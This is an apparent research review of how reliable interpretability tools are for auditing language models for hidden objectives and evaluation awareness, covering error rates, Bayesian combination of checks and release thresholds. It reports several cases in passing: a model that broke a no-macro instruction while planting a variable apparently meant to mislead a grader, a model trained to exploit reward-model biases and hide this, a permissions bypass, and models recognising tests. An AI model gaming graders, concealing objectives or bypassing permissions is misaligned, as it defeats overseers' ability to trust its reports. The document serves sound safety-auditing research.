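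The table's evidence comes from one task with 20 single-word answers. Forced choice kept its lead in AUROC in at least 98% of resamples of the secret words, messages and questions, so the result doesn't depend on a few easy words. It could still change if the list had 2,000 candidates, or if the candidates were whole sentences about a model's goals.

Attaching a confidence is hardest for an auditor who has neither a list nor labels, which is the usual position of someone looking for an unknown hidden objective. Torrielli and colleagues advise using the answer's probability or agreement to decide which answers to check by hand first. For that purpose, ranking matters more than calibration. The ranking will contain many mistakes on some oracles. On Gemma-2-9B, the AUROC of 0.67 means that a wrong answer outranks a right one in about a third of comparisons.

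An auditor can use the specific answers that an oracle gives across many messages as a candidate list for forced choice, although the list will omit any secret the oracle never writes. Each answer the auditor checks by hand also becomes a labeled example. Those examples come from the top of the ranking, so the auditor should also check some low-ranked answers before using the examples to rescale the scores.

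### Combining evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule applies to a tool's report in the same way as to several raters' votes or a matching SAE feature. The report multiplies the odds of the claim (the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false) by a factor called the likelihood ratio:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

For a report that a concept is present, the likelihood ratio is the tool's sensitivity divided by its false-alarm rate.

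Suppose that in 2% of transcripts, a model notices a mistake in its own answer but doesn't mention it. A tool catches 80% of these cases and raises a false alarm in 4% of the others. Before the tool flags a transcript, the odds that it is one of these cases are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.04 = 20, so the odds after a flag are about 0.408, which is a probability of 0.408/1.408, or 29%.

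In 10,000 transcripts, that means 160 true reports and 392 false alarms.

A second check with a likelihood ratio of 10 that is independent of the first raises the odds to 4.08 and the probability to 80%. Failed checks should count too, because an auditor who includes only the checks that a claim passed will overstate its probability. If the second check passes for 80% of true claims and 8% of false ones, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.92, or about 0.22, and lowers the probability from 29% to 8%.

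A calibrated confidence can also be used in the formula, but it already reflects how often the tool was right in the calibration data. Suppose an answer has a confidence of 80%, calibrated on a test in which 40% of answers were correct. Dividing the odds for 80% (4) by the odds for 40% (0.67) gives a likelihood ratio of 6. If only 5% of the tool's answers are correct in the new setting, an answer with the same score has a 24% chance of being right. This assumes that right and wrong answers each have the same distribution of scores as in the test.

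### Checks that overlap

If two checks share sources of error, the second ratio has to be measured among claims that have already passed the first check:

second ratio = *P*(passes second | passed first, claim true) / *P*(passes second | passed first, claim false)

In the example, the second check passes for 8% of all false claims. If it also passes for 8% of the first check's 392 false alarms, about 31 remain alongside 128 true reports, and the probability that a claim passing both checks is true is 80%. If both checks instead react to the same misleading passages, the second might pass for 40% of those false alarms. About 157 would then remain, the second check's ratio would be 0.80/0.40 = 2, and the probability would be 45%. If the second check passes for 80% of the false alarms, its ratio is 1, and the probability stays at 29%.

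The auditor therefore needs to run the second check on known false alarms from the first, which are scarce when the first check is good. A thousand negative cases would yield about 40 false alarms. If three of those passed the second check, the pass rate would be 7.5%, with a 95% interval from about 1.6% to 20%. If true claims pass 80% of the time, the final probability could be anywhere from about 62% to 95%.

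In Torrielli and colleagues' test, forced choice recovered some words that all 20 sampled answers had missed. To know whether it can also confirm a word found by sampling, we would need to know how often it picks the most common sampled answer when that answer is wrong. It probably does so often, because both methods use the same oracle's probabilities for the same activation. If an oracle writes "book" in 18 of 20 samples, "book" is almost certain to win the forced choice too, whether or not it is the secret word.

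Without data on how much the checks overlap, the auditor can report two probabilities, one with the second ratio set to 1 and one with it set to its full independent value. In the example, this gives a range from 29% to 80%. A check that works differently, such as an intervention on the target model, will usually justify a higher figure in that range than a second reading of the same activation would.

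### When the base rate is unknown

The base rate often matters more than the second check. In the table, the first check always has a likelihood ratio of 20, and the amount of evidence the second check adds varies.

| Base rate | Second check adds nothing | Second ratio of 2 | Second ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 4% | 7% | 29% |
| 2% | 29% | 45% | 80% |
| 20% | 83% | 91% | 98% |

At a base rate of 0.2%, two independent checks together give the same 29% confidence that the first check alone gives at a base rate of 2%. At a base rate of 20%, the first check alone gives slightly higher confidence than both checks give at 2%.

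For claims about transcripts, the tool's own reports can help estimate the base rate. If the tool detects 80% of true cases, has a 4% false-alarm rate, and flags 5.5% of a large collection, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a base rate of (0.055 − 0.04)/(0.80 − 0.04), or about 2%. If the false-alarm rate were 5%, the estimate would be about 0.7%.

The base rate is harder to estimate for a claim about a model's hidden objective, because there is no large collection of comparable models with known objectives. The auditor should report the likelihood ratio and the claim's probability under several plausible base rates. It also helps to state the break-even base rate, above which the claim is more likely true than false. This equals 1/(1 + likelihood ratio). For the first check alone, it is 1/21, or about 4.8%. An independent second check raises the combined ratio to 200 and lowers the break-even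 base rate to about 0.5%. If the second check adds only a factor of 2, the break-even base rate is 2.4%.

The auditor could then write: "The evidence multiplies the odds of this claim by 20 to 200, depending on how much the two checks overlap. If 2% of comparable cases have this property, the probability is between 29% and 80%." Readers who think 2% is too high or too low can substitute their own figure, which they couldn't do if the auditor reported only a final probability.

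## When a measured error rate applies to a new case

The likelihood ratio of 20 in the auditor's statement came from a test on other transcripts. It holds for a new transcript only if, on transcripts like it, the tool would catch the same share of true cases and raise false alarms equally often. The ratio can change if the new transcript is a different kind of case from those in the test. A different base rate doesn't affect it, because Bayes' rule takes the base rate as a separate input.

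Suppose a tool catches 90% of the mistakes that a model notices but doesn't mention in arithmetic, and 30% of those in legal reasoning. If 80% of the true cases in the test involve arithmetic, its measured sensitivity is 78%. If only 20% of the true cases in the audit do, its sensitivity there is 42%. In general,

sensitivity in use = Σ_g (share of true cases in use that are of type *g*) × (sensitivity for type *g*)

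An auditor who knows the types of case and has tested the tool on each can reweight the results to get the overall error rate for a new mix of cases. If the test left out a type, the error rate for that type is unknown and can't be worked out by reweighting the others. Joshi and colleagues connect this problem to *transportability*, the part of causal inference that studies when a result from one setting holds in another. Their examples of failure include model edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt and probes that fail on a new kind of data.

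### New concepts

Torrielli and colleagues tested whether calibrated confidence carries over to new concepts. They fitted Platt scaling to the probabilities of the oracle's answers on 10 of the 20 secret words, then measured the calibration error on the other 10. For comparison, they split the samples at random, so both halves could contain every word.

| Oracle | New words, before rescaling | New words, after | Familiar words, before | Familiar words, after |
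|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.172 | 0.128 | 0.258 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.142 | 0.030 | 0.138 | 0.030 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.072 | 0.101 | 0.046 | 0.026 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.184 | 0.040 | 0.152 | 0.021 |

On Qwen3-8B, rescaling removed nearly all the error for familiar words but left most of it for new ones. On Gemma-2-9B, it made the probabilities for new words worse. On Qwen3.6-27B, it worked equally well for both.

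Much of this variation probably comes from which ten words the researchers happened to draw, since they used only one random split. The oracle's written confidence was close to 100% for almost every answer, so we can estimate its accuracy on each group of words from the calibration error of that confidence. On Qwen3-8B, the oracle was right about 52% of the time on the ten words used for fitting and about 31% of the time on the ten used for testing. A calibrator fitted to 52% accuracy will be far too confident on the test words. On Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle's accuracy was similar on the two groups, at about 22% and 25%, so the split hardly tested how the calibrator handles a change in difficulty.

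Judging by the accuracy on each word, only about one random split in fifty would divide Qwen3-8B's words this unevenly. The typical gap between the halves would be about seven percentage points. The error of 0.128 is therefore probably higher than we should expect for a group of ten new words.

But an auditor usually has one new concept, and an average over ten hides most of the variation between them. Using Qwen3-8B's overall accuracy of 40% as the estimate for every word would give an average error of 18 points, and an error of more than 40 for "moon". Holding out each word in turn, with the calibrator fitted on the other 19, would be more informative. The existing samples are enough for this, and the spread of the 20 results would show how wrong a calibrated confidence can be for one unfamiliar word.

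Forced choice transferred somewhat better. After rescaling, its error was between 0.016 and 0.097 on new words, compared with 0.012 to 0.024 on familiar ones. For agreement among sampled answers, rescaling cut the error on new words from 0.145 to 0.012 on Qwen3.6-27B but raised it from 0.061 to 0.094 on Qwen3-8B. Without labels for the new concept, an auditor can't tell whether rescaling will reduce the error or increase it.

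These are all common English words, and the target models learned to hide them through similar training. A hidden goal differs from "moon" much more than "rock" does, and the experiment doesn't measure how reliable a confidence would remain for a goal.

### New layers and new inputs

A tool can also fail on a familiar concept if it reads a different part of the network. Reading halfway through the network works well on Qwen3-8B, but on Qwen3.6-27B it gives the 6% accuracy mentioned earlier, compared with 41% at three quarters of the depth.

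Torrielli and colleagues also tested every layer of all four models, using 100 samples per layer.

| Target model | Layers in the model | Where the oracle can read the word | Best layer | Accuracy at best layer | Accuracy at best layer used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 9 to 32 | 28 | 50% | 47% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64 | about 37 to 58 | 51 | 38% | 35% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | about 10 to 21 | 13 | 33% | 28% |
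| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 31 to 59 | 40 | 56% | 53% |

Each oracle had trained on activations from only three depths, but it could also read many of the layers in between. Moving a few layers within this readable region therefore has little effect on accuracy, and differences of three to five points are within the noise for 100 samples. Outside the region, the oracle loses almost all its accuracy. The region's position in a new model can't be predicted from the other models, since it starts past the middle of Qwen3.6-27B and ends around the middle of Gemma-2-9B. An auditor can locate it by training a copy of the new target model to hide a known word and testing the oracle on each layer. This test shows where the oracle can read a secret word, but another concept may be readable at different layers.

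Accuracy also depends on the messages sent to the target model. The 41% accuracy for Qwen3.6-27B is one of three figures the study reports for the same oracle at the same layer. The sweep over layers, which used five messages, gave 35%, and the main test, which used 100 messages and three versions of the question, gave 23%. An auditor who took 41% as the oracle's general sensitivity would therefore probably overestimate it.

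Even changing the software that runs a model can alter the activations a tool receives. On Qwen3.6-27B, one implementation of attention (the step in which a model combines information from different tokens) produced activations whose cosine similarity to those from the reference version was only 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. Two other implementations stayed above 0.9999. The model still generated the same text, so its output would not have revealed the change.

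For natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the largest gap may be between ordinary documents and conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the Claude NLAs on a corpus that was about 95% pretraining-style text and measured confabulation on similar text. Their audits mostly concern chats and coding sessions. The error rates could be similar there, but finding out would require measuring them on transcripts.

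### Changed models

A model's developers may keep training it after an auditor has tested a tool on it. In Dingeto's experiments with small models trained on stories, probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. The information was still there in a different arrangement. Dingeto recovered it by fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones:

**h**_old ≈ *A* **h**_new + **b**

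He ran the same texts through both versions and fitted the matrix *A* and the vector **b** to about 7,000 pairs of activations. This needs no labels, because each pair comes from the same text. The old probes then worked as well as before. The method also worked between models trained separately from different random seeds, in all nine cases tested. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost accuracy, so the training had also stretched or skewed the activations.

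Studies of larger models sometimes show much smaller effects. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to versions produced by further training. On the main dataset, AUROC started between 0.88 and 0.93 and changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would complete a task correctly. Probes trained on early versions of Apertus-8B had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.77 on later versions.

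*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a larger effect from reinforcement learning on a coding task. The score of a probe trained on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted to each new version fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. The other half may have remained because later versions no longer store some of the information in a form that a probe can read.

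Realignment can't repair that second kind of loss. Dingeto showed this by training Pythia-160M with an extra term in the training objective that kept chosen words easy for a probe to detect, then continuing without the term. The AUROC of newly fitted probes fell from 0.98–0.99 to 0.83–0.85 within 250 steps, and later approached the level of a model that never had the term. Because these probes were fitted to the changed model, the drop shows that the words had become harder to detect.

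The token position of the activation also matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) tracked what models represent about who wrote a text. Probes from the base model changed little at the text's own tokens but transferred only partly at the last token before the answer, and hardly at all for Gemma 3 4B on newspaper text. A retest on tokens from the prompt could therefore miss a failure at the tokens where an auditor most wants to read the model.

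*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found similar variation across kinds of update. Most probes still worked after quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Fine-tuning often broke them, and it damaged some probes much more than others. The study recommends retesting whenever the weights change. That is sensible even if most probes keep working, because a broken probe still outputs a score, and you can't tell from the score that the probe is broken.

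Less is known about verbalizers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, including the original pretrained model, but they say they did not study this carefully and give no figures. The claim is plausible because fine-tuning usually changes a large model much less than Dingeto's training changed his small ones. But an NLA could still get the themes right on a new version while getting more details wrong, and an informal reader of its fluent explanations would easily miss that. Measuring the reconstruction error on the new version is a quick first check. A large increase shows that the NLA no longer fits, but a stable error doesn't show that its individual claims are still right.

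An error rate can also stop applying if someone optimizes explanations for the score used to measure it, because optimization selects for any errors that the score misses.

### From the text to the model's beliefs

The published error rates cover claims about the input text. They are hardest to apply to claims about what a model believes or intends, which nobody can check directly.

In one case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview was told during training to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and put a variable named "No_macro_used", set to true, at the top of its script. The NLA explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. Anyone can check that the script contains the macro and the variable, but the claim about the trick could still be false. For example, the model might have written the variable to acknowledge the instruction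 and then failed to follow it.

The same verbalizer writes claims about the text and claims about the model's thoughts, which is a reason to expect their error rates to be related. If it invented the topic of every text, none of its other claims would deserve trust. Describing texts accurately is much weaker evidence that it describes thoughts accurately, because it learned the two kinds of claim from material of different quality. The writer of the summaries it first trained on had read the texts but only imagined what a model would be thinking. The verbalizer could therefore have learned to describe texts well and add plausible guesses about thoughts. Reconstruction training does little to correct a false guess that barely affects the score.

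### Three manipulations of evaluation awareness

Since nobody can observe whether a model believes it is being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect the belief and checked whether the NLA measure moved in the expected direction. They used Claude Opus 4.6 throughout. As before, they counted a transcript as showing awareness if the grader flagged any of 50 explanations, a rule that allows false alarms. A separate grader recorded whether the model wrote that it might be in a test.

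The first comparison was between tests and real use. The tests were seven alignment evaluations, which test for harmful behavior, and nine capability evaluations, which measure skill. Real use consisted of internal coding sessions, ordinary user traffic, and traffic that safety filters had flagged. The measure exceeded 5% on ten evaluations, and on seven of those the model never openly mentioned being tested.

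The second manipulation was the steering experiment described earlier, in which the measure rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations. On two of these, both question sets, the model made no open remarks about testing. In an earlier audit of the same model, the researchers had subtracted increasing amounts of the vector on nine alignment evaluations. On six of them, the model had shown almost no awareness of being tested even before the subtraction. On the other three, both the NLA measure and the model's open remarks decreased steadily as the subtraction became stronger.

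For the third manipulation, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. One original prompt presented data from a chemical analysis and four lettered answers. In the rewritten version, a user says they have just made a compound in the lab and asks for help working out which of four it is. The researchers left the system prompts unchanged and spot-checked that the tasks were still the same. After the rewriting, the measure was equal or lower on all eleven evaluations. This result isn't decisive, because several differences were within the noise and a measure that starts near zero can barely decrease.

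The blackmail evaluation was an exception to the general pattern because the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested. Sparse sampling can't fully explain this, since the explanations next to those remarks didn't mention testing either. This is a serious weakness because the blackmail evaluation was the only one where the model openly mentioned being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, so it is the only one where the model's own words provide a substantial number of positive cases to compare with.

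### The case for and against accepting the measure

The best argument for the measure is that the three experiments cover each other's weaknesses. A tool that only recognized test-like prompts could pass the comparison with real use and the rewriting test, but steering changes the measure without changing the prompt. Steering might insert the idea of testing into the activations that the verbalizer reads, but the researchers inserted nothing in the other two experiments. The decrease in open remarks also suggests that the steering vector affects something that influences what the model writes. We would expect all of these results if the measure tracks the model's belief.

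However, Šekrst and Geld's rival explanation, that the activations reflect only how much the input resembles test material, also fits all of these results. The steering vector comes from a prompt about testing, so it may carry the same information. It might also affect the model's open remarks by making testing a more active topic, which the model is then more likely to write about.

Some evidence in the study directly supports this rival explanation. The grader counted phrases such as "GPQA-style question" as awareness, but GPQA is a benchmark, and the phrase might describe only the question's format. In the two flagged coding sessions, the measure tracked the topic of evaluation design, although no test was taking place.

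The published experiments can't separate the two explanations, because they change the input's resemblance to a test and the likely belief together. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the general problem with sentiment and topic, which no method can identify separately if they always change together in the available data. A case in which only the input's resemblance to a test changed, or only the likely belief, would help.

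One such case would be a student who pastes benchmark questions into a long, ordinary conversation about an upcoming exam. The format matches a benchmark, but the context suggests real use. The opposite case would be a realistic coding task with one detail that reveals the simulation, such as company records that all date from the same minute. If the measure stayed low for the student and rose after the revealing detail, it would be tracking something closer to a belief. If it rose for the student but did not change after the detail, the format would be the better explanation.

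Until someone runs experiments of this kind, the results show only that the measure detects some internal difference between tests and real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect unverbalized awareness of evaluation. That is reasonable if "awareness" covers any internal registration of a test, but it goes beyond the evidence if the word means a belief the model could act on.

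### Relative and absolute readings

The researchers recommend the measure only for comparisons because they do not claim it is a probability. If it marks 20% of transcripts as aware, this doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, or that it is 20% confident of this in each transcript.

Even in a comparison, the direction of a difference is easier to interpret than its size. The any-of-50 rule flags a transcript if any of 50 explanations mentions testing, which can make the same proportional change in the explanations look negligible or substantial. If explanations at different tokens were independent, halving the share that mention testing from 10% to 5% would lower the share of flagged transcripts only from 99.5% to 92%. Halving it from 1% to 0.5% would lower the share flagged from 39% to 22%.

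Comparisons between evaluations are less reliable than comparisons within one. A sample of 50 tokens covers most of a 60-token response but only 1% of a 5,000-token response, where it can easily miss a brief sign of awareness. A long agentic task could therefore score lower than a short quiz even if the model suspected a test in both. The blackmail result suggests that such errors occur, so it would be risky to use the measure to rank the 16 evaluations by awareness.

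Comparing the original and rewritten versions of one evaluation avoids much of this problem if the responses have similar lengths and the same kinds of content. Researchers could make other comparisons fairer by sampling the same fraction of each response and reporting the share of explanations that mention testing. A lower share would then be less likely to result from the sampling rule, but it could still result from the verbalizer working less well on one kind of transcript.

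### When a tool reports nothing

The blackmail evaluation also shows how a tool can be silent about something that is present. The value of silence as evidence follows from the same two error rates as the value of a report:

likelihood ratio of silence = (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is hiding a listed word, and the tool rarely raises false alarms. If the tool detects 95% of hidden words, a negative result lowers that chance to about 1%. At the Qwen3-8B oracle's 41% sensitivity, a negative result lowers it only to about 13%. The Gemma-2-9B oracle never found "wave" in 300 attempts, so a negative result for that word leaves the chance at about 20%.

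A tool sometimes receives information but leaves it out when writing its explanation. In one of Dingeto's story experiments, a probe could read certain details from the activation 55% to 72% of the time, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. An NLA explanation also has room for only a few snippets, which must cover whatever most helps reconstruct the activation. A concept that contributes little to the reconstruction may never appear, even if it matters a lot to an auditor. Asking an oracle about the concept avoids the space limit, but the question may prompt a guess.

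A tool can also miss something because nobody used it on the relevant part of the network. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a model trained to exploit flaws in its scoring system. When they read a layer just before the middle, where earlier research had found a related feature, the explanations mentioned the idea of exploiting known scoring flaws. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual habits but not the idea that connected them. The researchers used the same depth for their main tests on three Claude models. An auditor who read only at that depth would have found no sign of the root cause.

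The choice of tokens creates similar gaps. The mentions appeared most often at the token that marks the start of the model's turn, so a random sample from the body of the response would probably contain fewer. An NLA produces about 500 tokens of text for each activation, so the researchers consider it impractical to read the output for every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

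A verbalizer may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger activates. A model with a backdoor may be unable to describe the trigger, even though other interpretability methods can detect it. They call this concern speculative and say it doesn't seem to have been a barrier in their audits so far. Their experience is only mildly reassuring, because an audit that missed something inexpressible would usually look the same as one with nothing to find.

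An auditor can learn more from a tool's failure to report a concept by testing the tool on known positive cases, with the same layer, choice of tokens and model version as in the audit. If the tool reported the concept in 57 of 60 such cases, its sensitivity would be about 95%, and a negative result would divide the odds that the concept is present by about 20. At the lower end of the 95% interval, a sensitivity of about 86%, it would divide them by about 7. These figures apply only to instances that resemble the test cases. If a verbalizer might be unable to express the concept, the auditor would also need a method that doesn't depend on words, such as a probe trained on examples of the behavior.

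## How much evidence different decisions need

An auditor who has estimated the probability of a claim still has to decide what to do about it. A 29% chance that a model noticed a mistake and didn't mention it is enough to justify rereading the transcript, but not enough to justify publishing an accusation, because a false accusation does more harm than an unnecessary rereading.

### A threshold for acting

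Suppose a claim is true with probability *p*. Acting on it costs *F* if it is false (a false alarm), and failing to act costs *M* if it is true (a miss). On average, acting costs (1 − *p*)*F* and not acting costs *pM*, so acting is cheaper when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the auditor should investigate once the probability that the claim is true reaches 10%. The threshold rises to 80% when a false accusation is four times as bad as a miss. Only the ratio matters, and a rough estimate of it is often enough. If colleagues can't agree whether a miss is 5 or 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold lies between 5% and 17%, and they need to settle the disagreement only for claims whose probability falls in that range.

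The rule is equivalent to acting when the odds exceed *F*/*M*. Dividing *F*/*M* by the odds before the evidence gives the likelihood ratio needed to act. At a base rate of 2%, that ratio is about 5.4 for investigating and about 196 for accusing. In the earlier example, the evidence multiplied the odds by 20 to 200, depending on how much two checks overlapped. The auditor can therefore open an investigation without measuring the overlap, but an accusation is justified only if the checks are almost completely independent.

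A further check is worth running only if its result could move the probability across the threshold. In that example, failing the second check lowers the probability from 29% to 8%, which would take the transcript off the list for investigation. At a base rate of 0.2%, passing both checks raises the probability to at most 29%, so the second check couldn't justify an accusation.

The rule needs a calibrated probability because, as Torrielli and colleagues point out, an uncalibrated score puts the threshold in the wrong place. Applied to the Qwen3-8B oracle's written confidence, an 80% threshold would accept nearly every answer, although only 41% of the answers are right.

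### Choosing what to investigate

The Russian answers from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 show how a tool can start an investigation. The NLA explanations repeatedly mentioned the user's supposed native language, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought this looked like a fault in training. They guessed that prompts had been translated into English and paired with responses in the original language, and they later found such pairs. A model trained on them would learn to look for faint signs of the user's "real" language.

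The NLA didn't have to be reliable to justify searching the training data. A search takes some staff time, while missing the fault could mean releasing a model that has it. If a miss is nine times as bad as a wasted search, a 10% chance that the NLA is right justifies the search. Searching the data shows whether the mismatched pairs exist, and retraining the model without them would directly test whether they caused the switching.

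The NLA may deserve less credit than this account suggests. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026) described the behavior to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause, and asked each model ten times for its five most likely explanations. Opus 4.1 put the malformed data first in nine attempts and among its top three in all ten. Opus 4.5 put it first in three attempts and in the top three in six. The researchers knew the answer when they wrote the description, which may have made the cause easier to guess. Even so, an investigator could probably have come up with the hypothesis without reading any activations.

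They expect a frontier model to find a roughly correct hypothesis for most unexpected behaviors within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, an auditor mainly needs help choosing between hypotheses. The NLA did give a reason to search for this one first, because its explanations mentioned the language of the coming answer and almost no other foreign language.

### Explaining a behavior

The case of the rigged calculator needs stronger evidence, because an auditor might accuse the model of deceiving a user who had no way to check. In automated tests, Opus 4.6 had sometimes ignored surprising tool results. In this example, the system prompt included an instruction to report results accurately and a note that the user couldn't see the tool's output. The tool returned 492, but the model answered 491 without mentioning the tool's result.

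The NLA explanations suggested something milder, that the model had relied on its own earlier answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an *attribution graph*. This graph produced the estimate, mentioned earlier, that an SAE feature for "ends in 91" influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. It uses gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a feature's value changed slightly.

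This is better support than a second NLA reading, since it comes from a different method and estimates influence rather than presence. It is still an estimate based on small changes. Suppressing the "ends in 91" feature and checking whether the model still answered 492 would be a more direct test. A simpler test would be to give the model a problem it can't solve without the tool. If the explanation is right, the model should report the tool's number even if it is wrong.

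The graph accounts for the number 491 but not for why the model didn't mention the discrepancy, and an accusation of deception would be about that omission. An auditor could reasonably report that the model relied on its own earlier answer, but shouldn't report that the model meant to hide the tool's result or that the graph rules this out.

### How a tool with many false claims can help

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help with a whole audit. They audited the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring system. Those researchers first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models (models that score another model's answers during training). Some preferences were harmless, such as liking recipes with chocolate, and some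 were harmful, such as avoiding telling people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so.

An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the root cause. It could always talk to the model, and in some runs it could also use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data.

- Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without any access to the training data. The NLA's own training text didn't include the invented documents, though the NLA started as a copy of the model that had learned them.
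- The NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. The SAE didn't reliably help with or without the data.
- When agents could search only the data from the first stage, which contained the invented documents, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.
- The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of individual habits that agents found.

The researchers had changed the grader's instructions so that it gave more credit for evidence from inside the model. The success rates depend on this grader, so the NLA's advantage may be somewhat smaller than it appears.

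In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then ran the NLA across the response and found explanations describing this as a known reward-model bias. One such phrase is enough to suggest a hypothesis, even if most of the NLA's other claims are wrong. Suppose one in 500 of an auditor's own ideas is right, one in 10 of the tool's leads is right, and each takes an hour to check. Finding a correct one would take 500 hours on average without the tool and 10 hours with it.

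The calculation assumes that a check is quick and conclusive. If the auditor can't check a claim, as with most claims about beliefs, it stays in the report even if it's false. The audit's main measure also covers only whether a report established the root cause, so a high success rate wouldn't show that the reports' other statements were true.

### Evidence that the tools add little

A tool can also be accurate but useless. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with a benchmark called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). They ran a target model on several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had another model pick out unexpected behavior. An agent then edited the prompts to find out what changed that behavior. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code that returns a random whole number from 2 to 11, usually giving the range as 2 to 9. It made this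 mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the agent renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

Claude Opus 4.8 then read each original transcript with a proposed edit and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. In some runs, it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times.

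None of the tools improved Opus's predictions. On 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, the AUROC changed by −0.005 with the oracle, −0.012 with the NLA and −0.005 with the SAE, and none of these changes is distinguishable from zero. Allowing more tool calls, using another target model or using other predictors made no difference. The tools' output nearly always described both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but Opus could usually see both in the transcript already. Opus needed to know whether the edited part caused the behavior, and the NLA explanations stated this explicitly for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit did change the behavior.

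The hidden-objective audit had a different result, probably because a planted objective produces output that seems out of place. A mention of reward-model bias stands out in a conversation about a recipe. The cause of the misread code was in the prompt, so a description of that cause didn't stand out. The Russian answers are like the planted objective in this respect, because the NLA explanations mentioned Russian before the prompt gave any plausible cue. These tools are therefore likely to help an auditor more in finding something that training put into a model than in explaining the model's reaction to a particular prompt. However, CHIVE mostly covers simple behaviors, and it excluded interventions on the model because they would have nearly revealed the answer.

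Activation oracles have also done badly on tests closer to safety work. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli and colleagues (2026) designed three tasks that an oracle couldn't solve by recovering the text near an activation. The released Qwen3 oracles scored at or near chance on all three. One task used 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", which appeared in answers both to complete problems and to problems with a measurement missing. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a fuller account on the LessWrong forum, reports that the oracle gave the same verdict for 53 of the 54 phrases whether or not the problem was complete, and that it never identified what was missing.

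In another test, 49.4% of the oracle's 77 answers were vague or generic. Vague answers can inflate any measure of usefulness, because a lenient scorer may count "the model is uncertain about the problem" as correct even though it gives an auditor nothing to investigate.

Some of these tests were small. The one for sycophancy used ten prompts with a hint about the user's opinion and ten without, so its AUROC of 0.60 is compatible with both chance and a fairly useful signal. The oracles did better on narrower tasks, such as detecting a slight artificial push towards talking like a pirate before it showed in the model's text. Jakkli and colleagues think the problems look fixable, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest reductions in vagueness and hallucination.

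### Deciding whether to release a model

For a release decision, the same threshold means that it takes less evidence to justify a delay than to justify release. If releasing a model with a harmful hidden objective would be 99 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, the developer should delay when the probability of such an objective is above 1%. A tool's report of one can therefore justify a delay even if the report is probably false. To justify release, the evidence has to bring the probability below 1%. If the probability starts at 5%, a tool that never raises false alarms would have to detect about 81% of such objectives for a negative result to be enough. At the 41% sensitivity of the Qwen3-8B oracle on secret words, a negative result would leave the probability at 3%.

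Developers usually explain their release decisions in a *system card*, a report published with the model. Anthropic says in its card for Opus 4.6 that it experimented with activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". According to the unofficial summary *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic studied Claude Mythos Preview using SAE features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and estimated from gradients which features affected the output. Karvonen and colleagues note that the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 describe using such tools on questions with no known answer, such as whether a model is privately reasoning about its grader. Most of these examples come with caveats about how far to trust the tool.

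A caveat about accuracy doesn't cover everything a reader may infer. In a blog post on the CHIVE results, Karvonen and colleagues discuss a system-card claim that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". The claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it thought this illegitimate. That is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and the tools gave no help with such claims in CHIVE. Because it is also reassuring, a release decision that relied on it would need it to be very probably true.

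Karvonen and colleagues add that most case studies in system cards don't report what someone would have concluded from the transcript alone. Without that, readers can't tell how much the tool contributed. Reporting both conclusions would take little extra work, because the transcript already exists.

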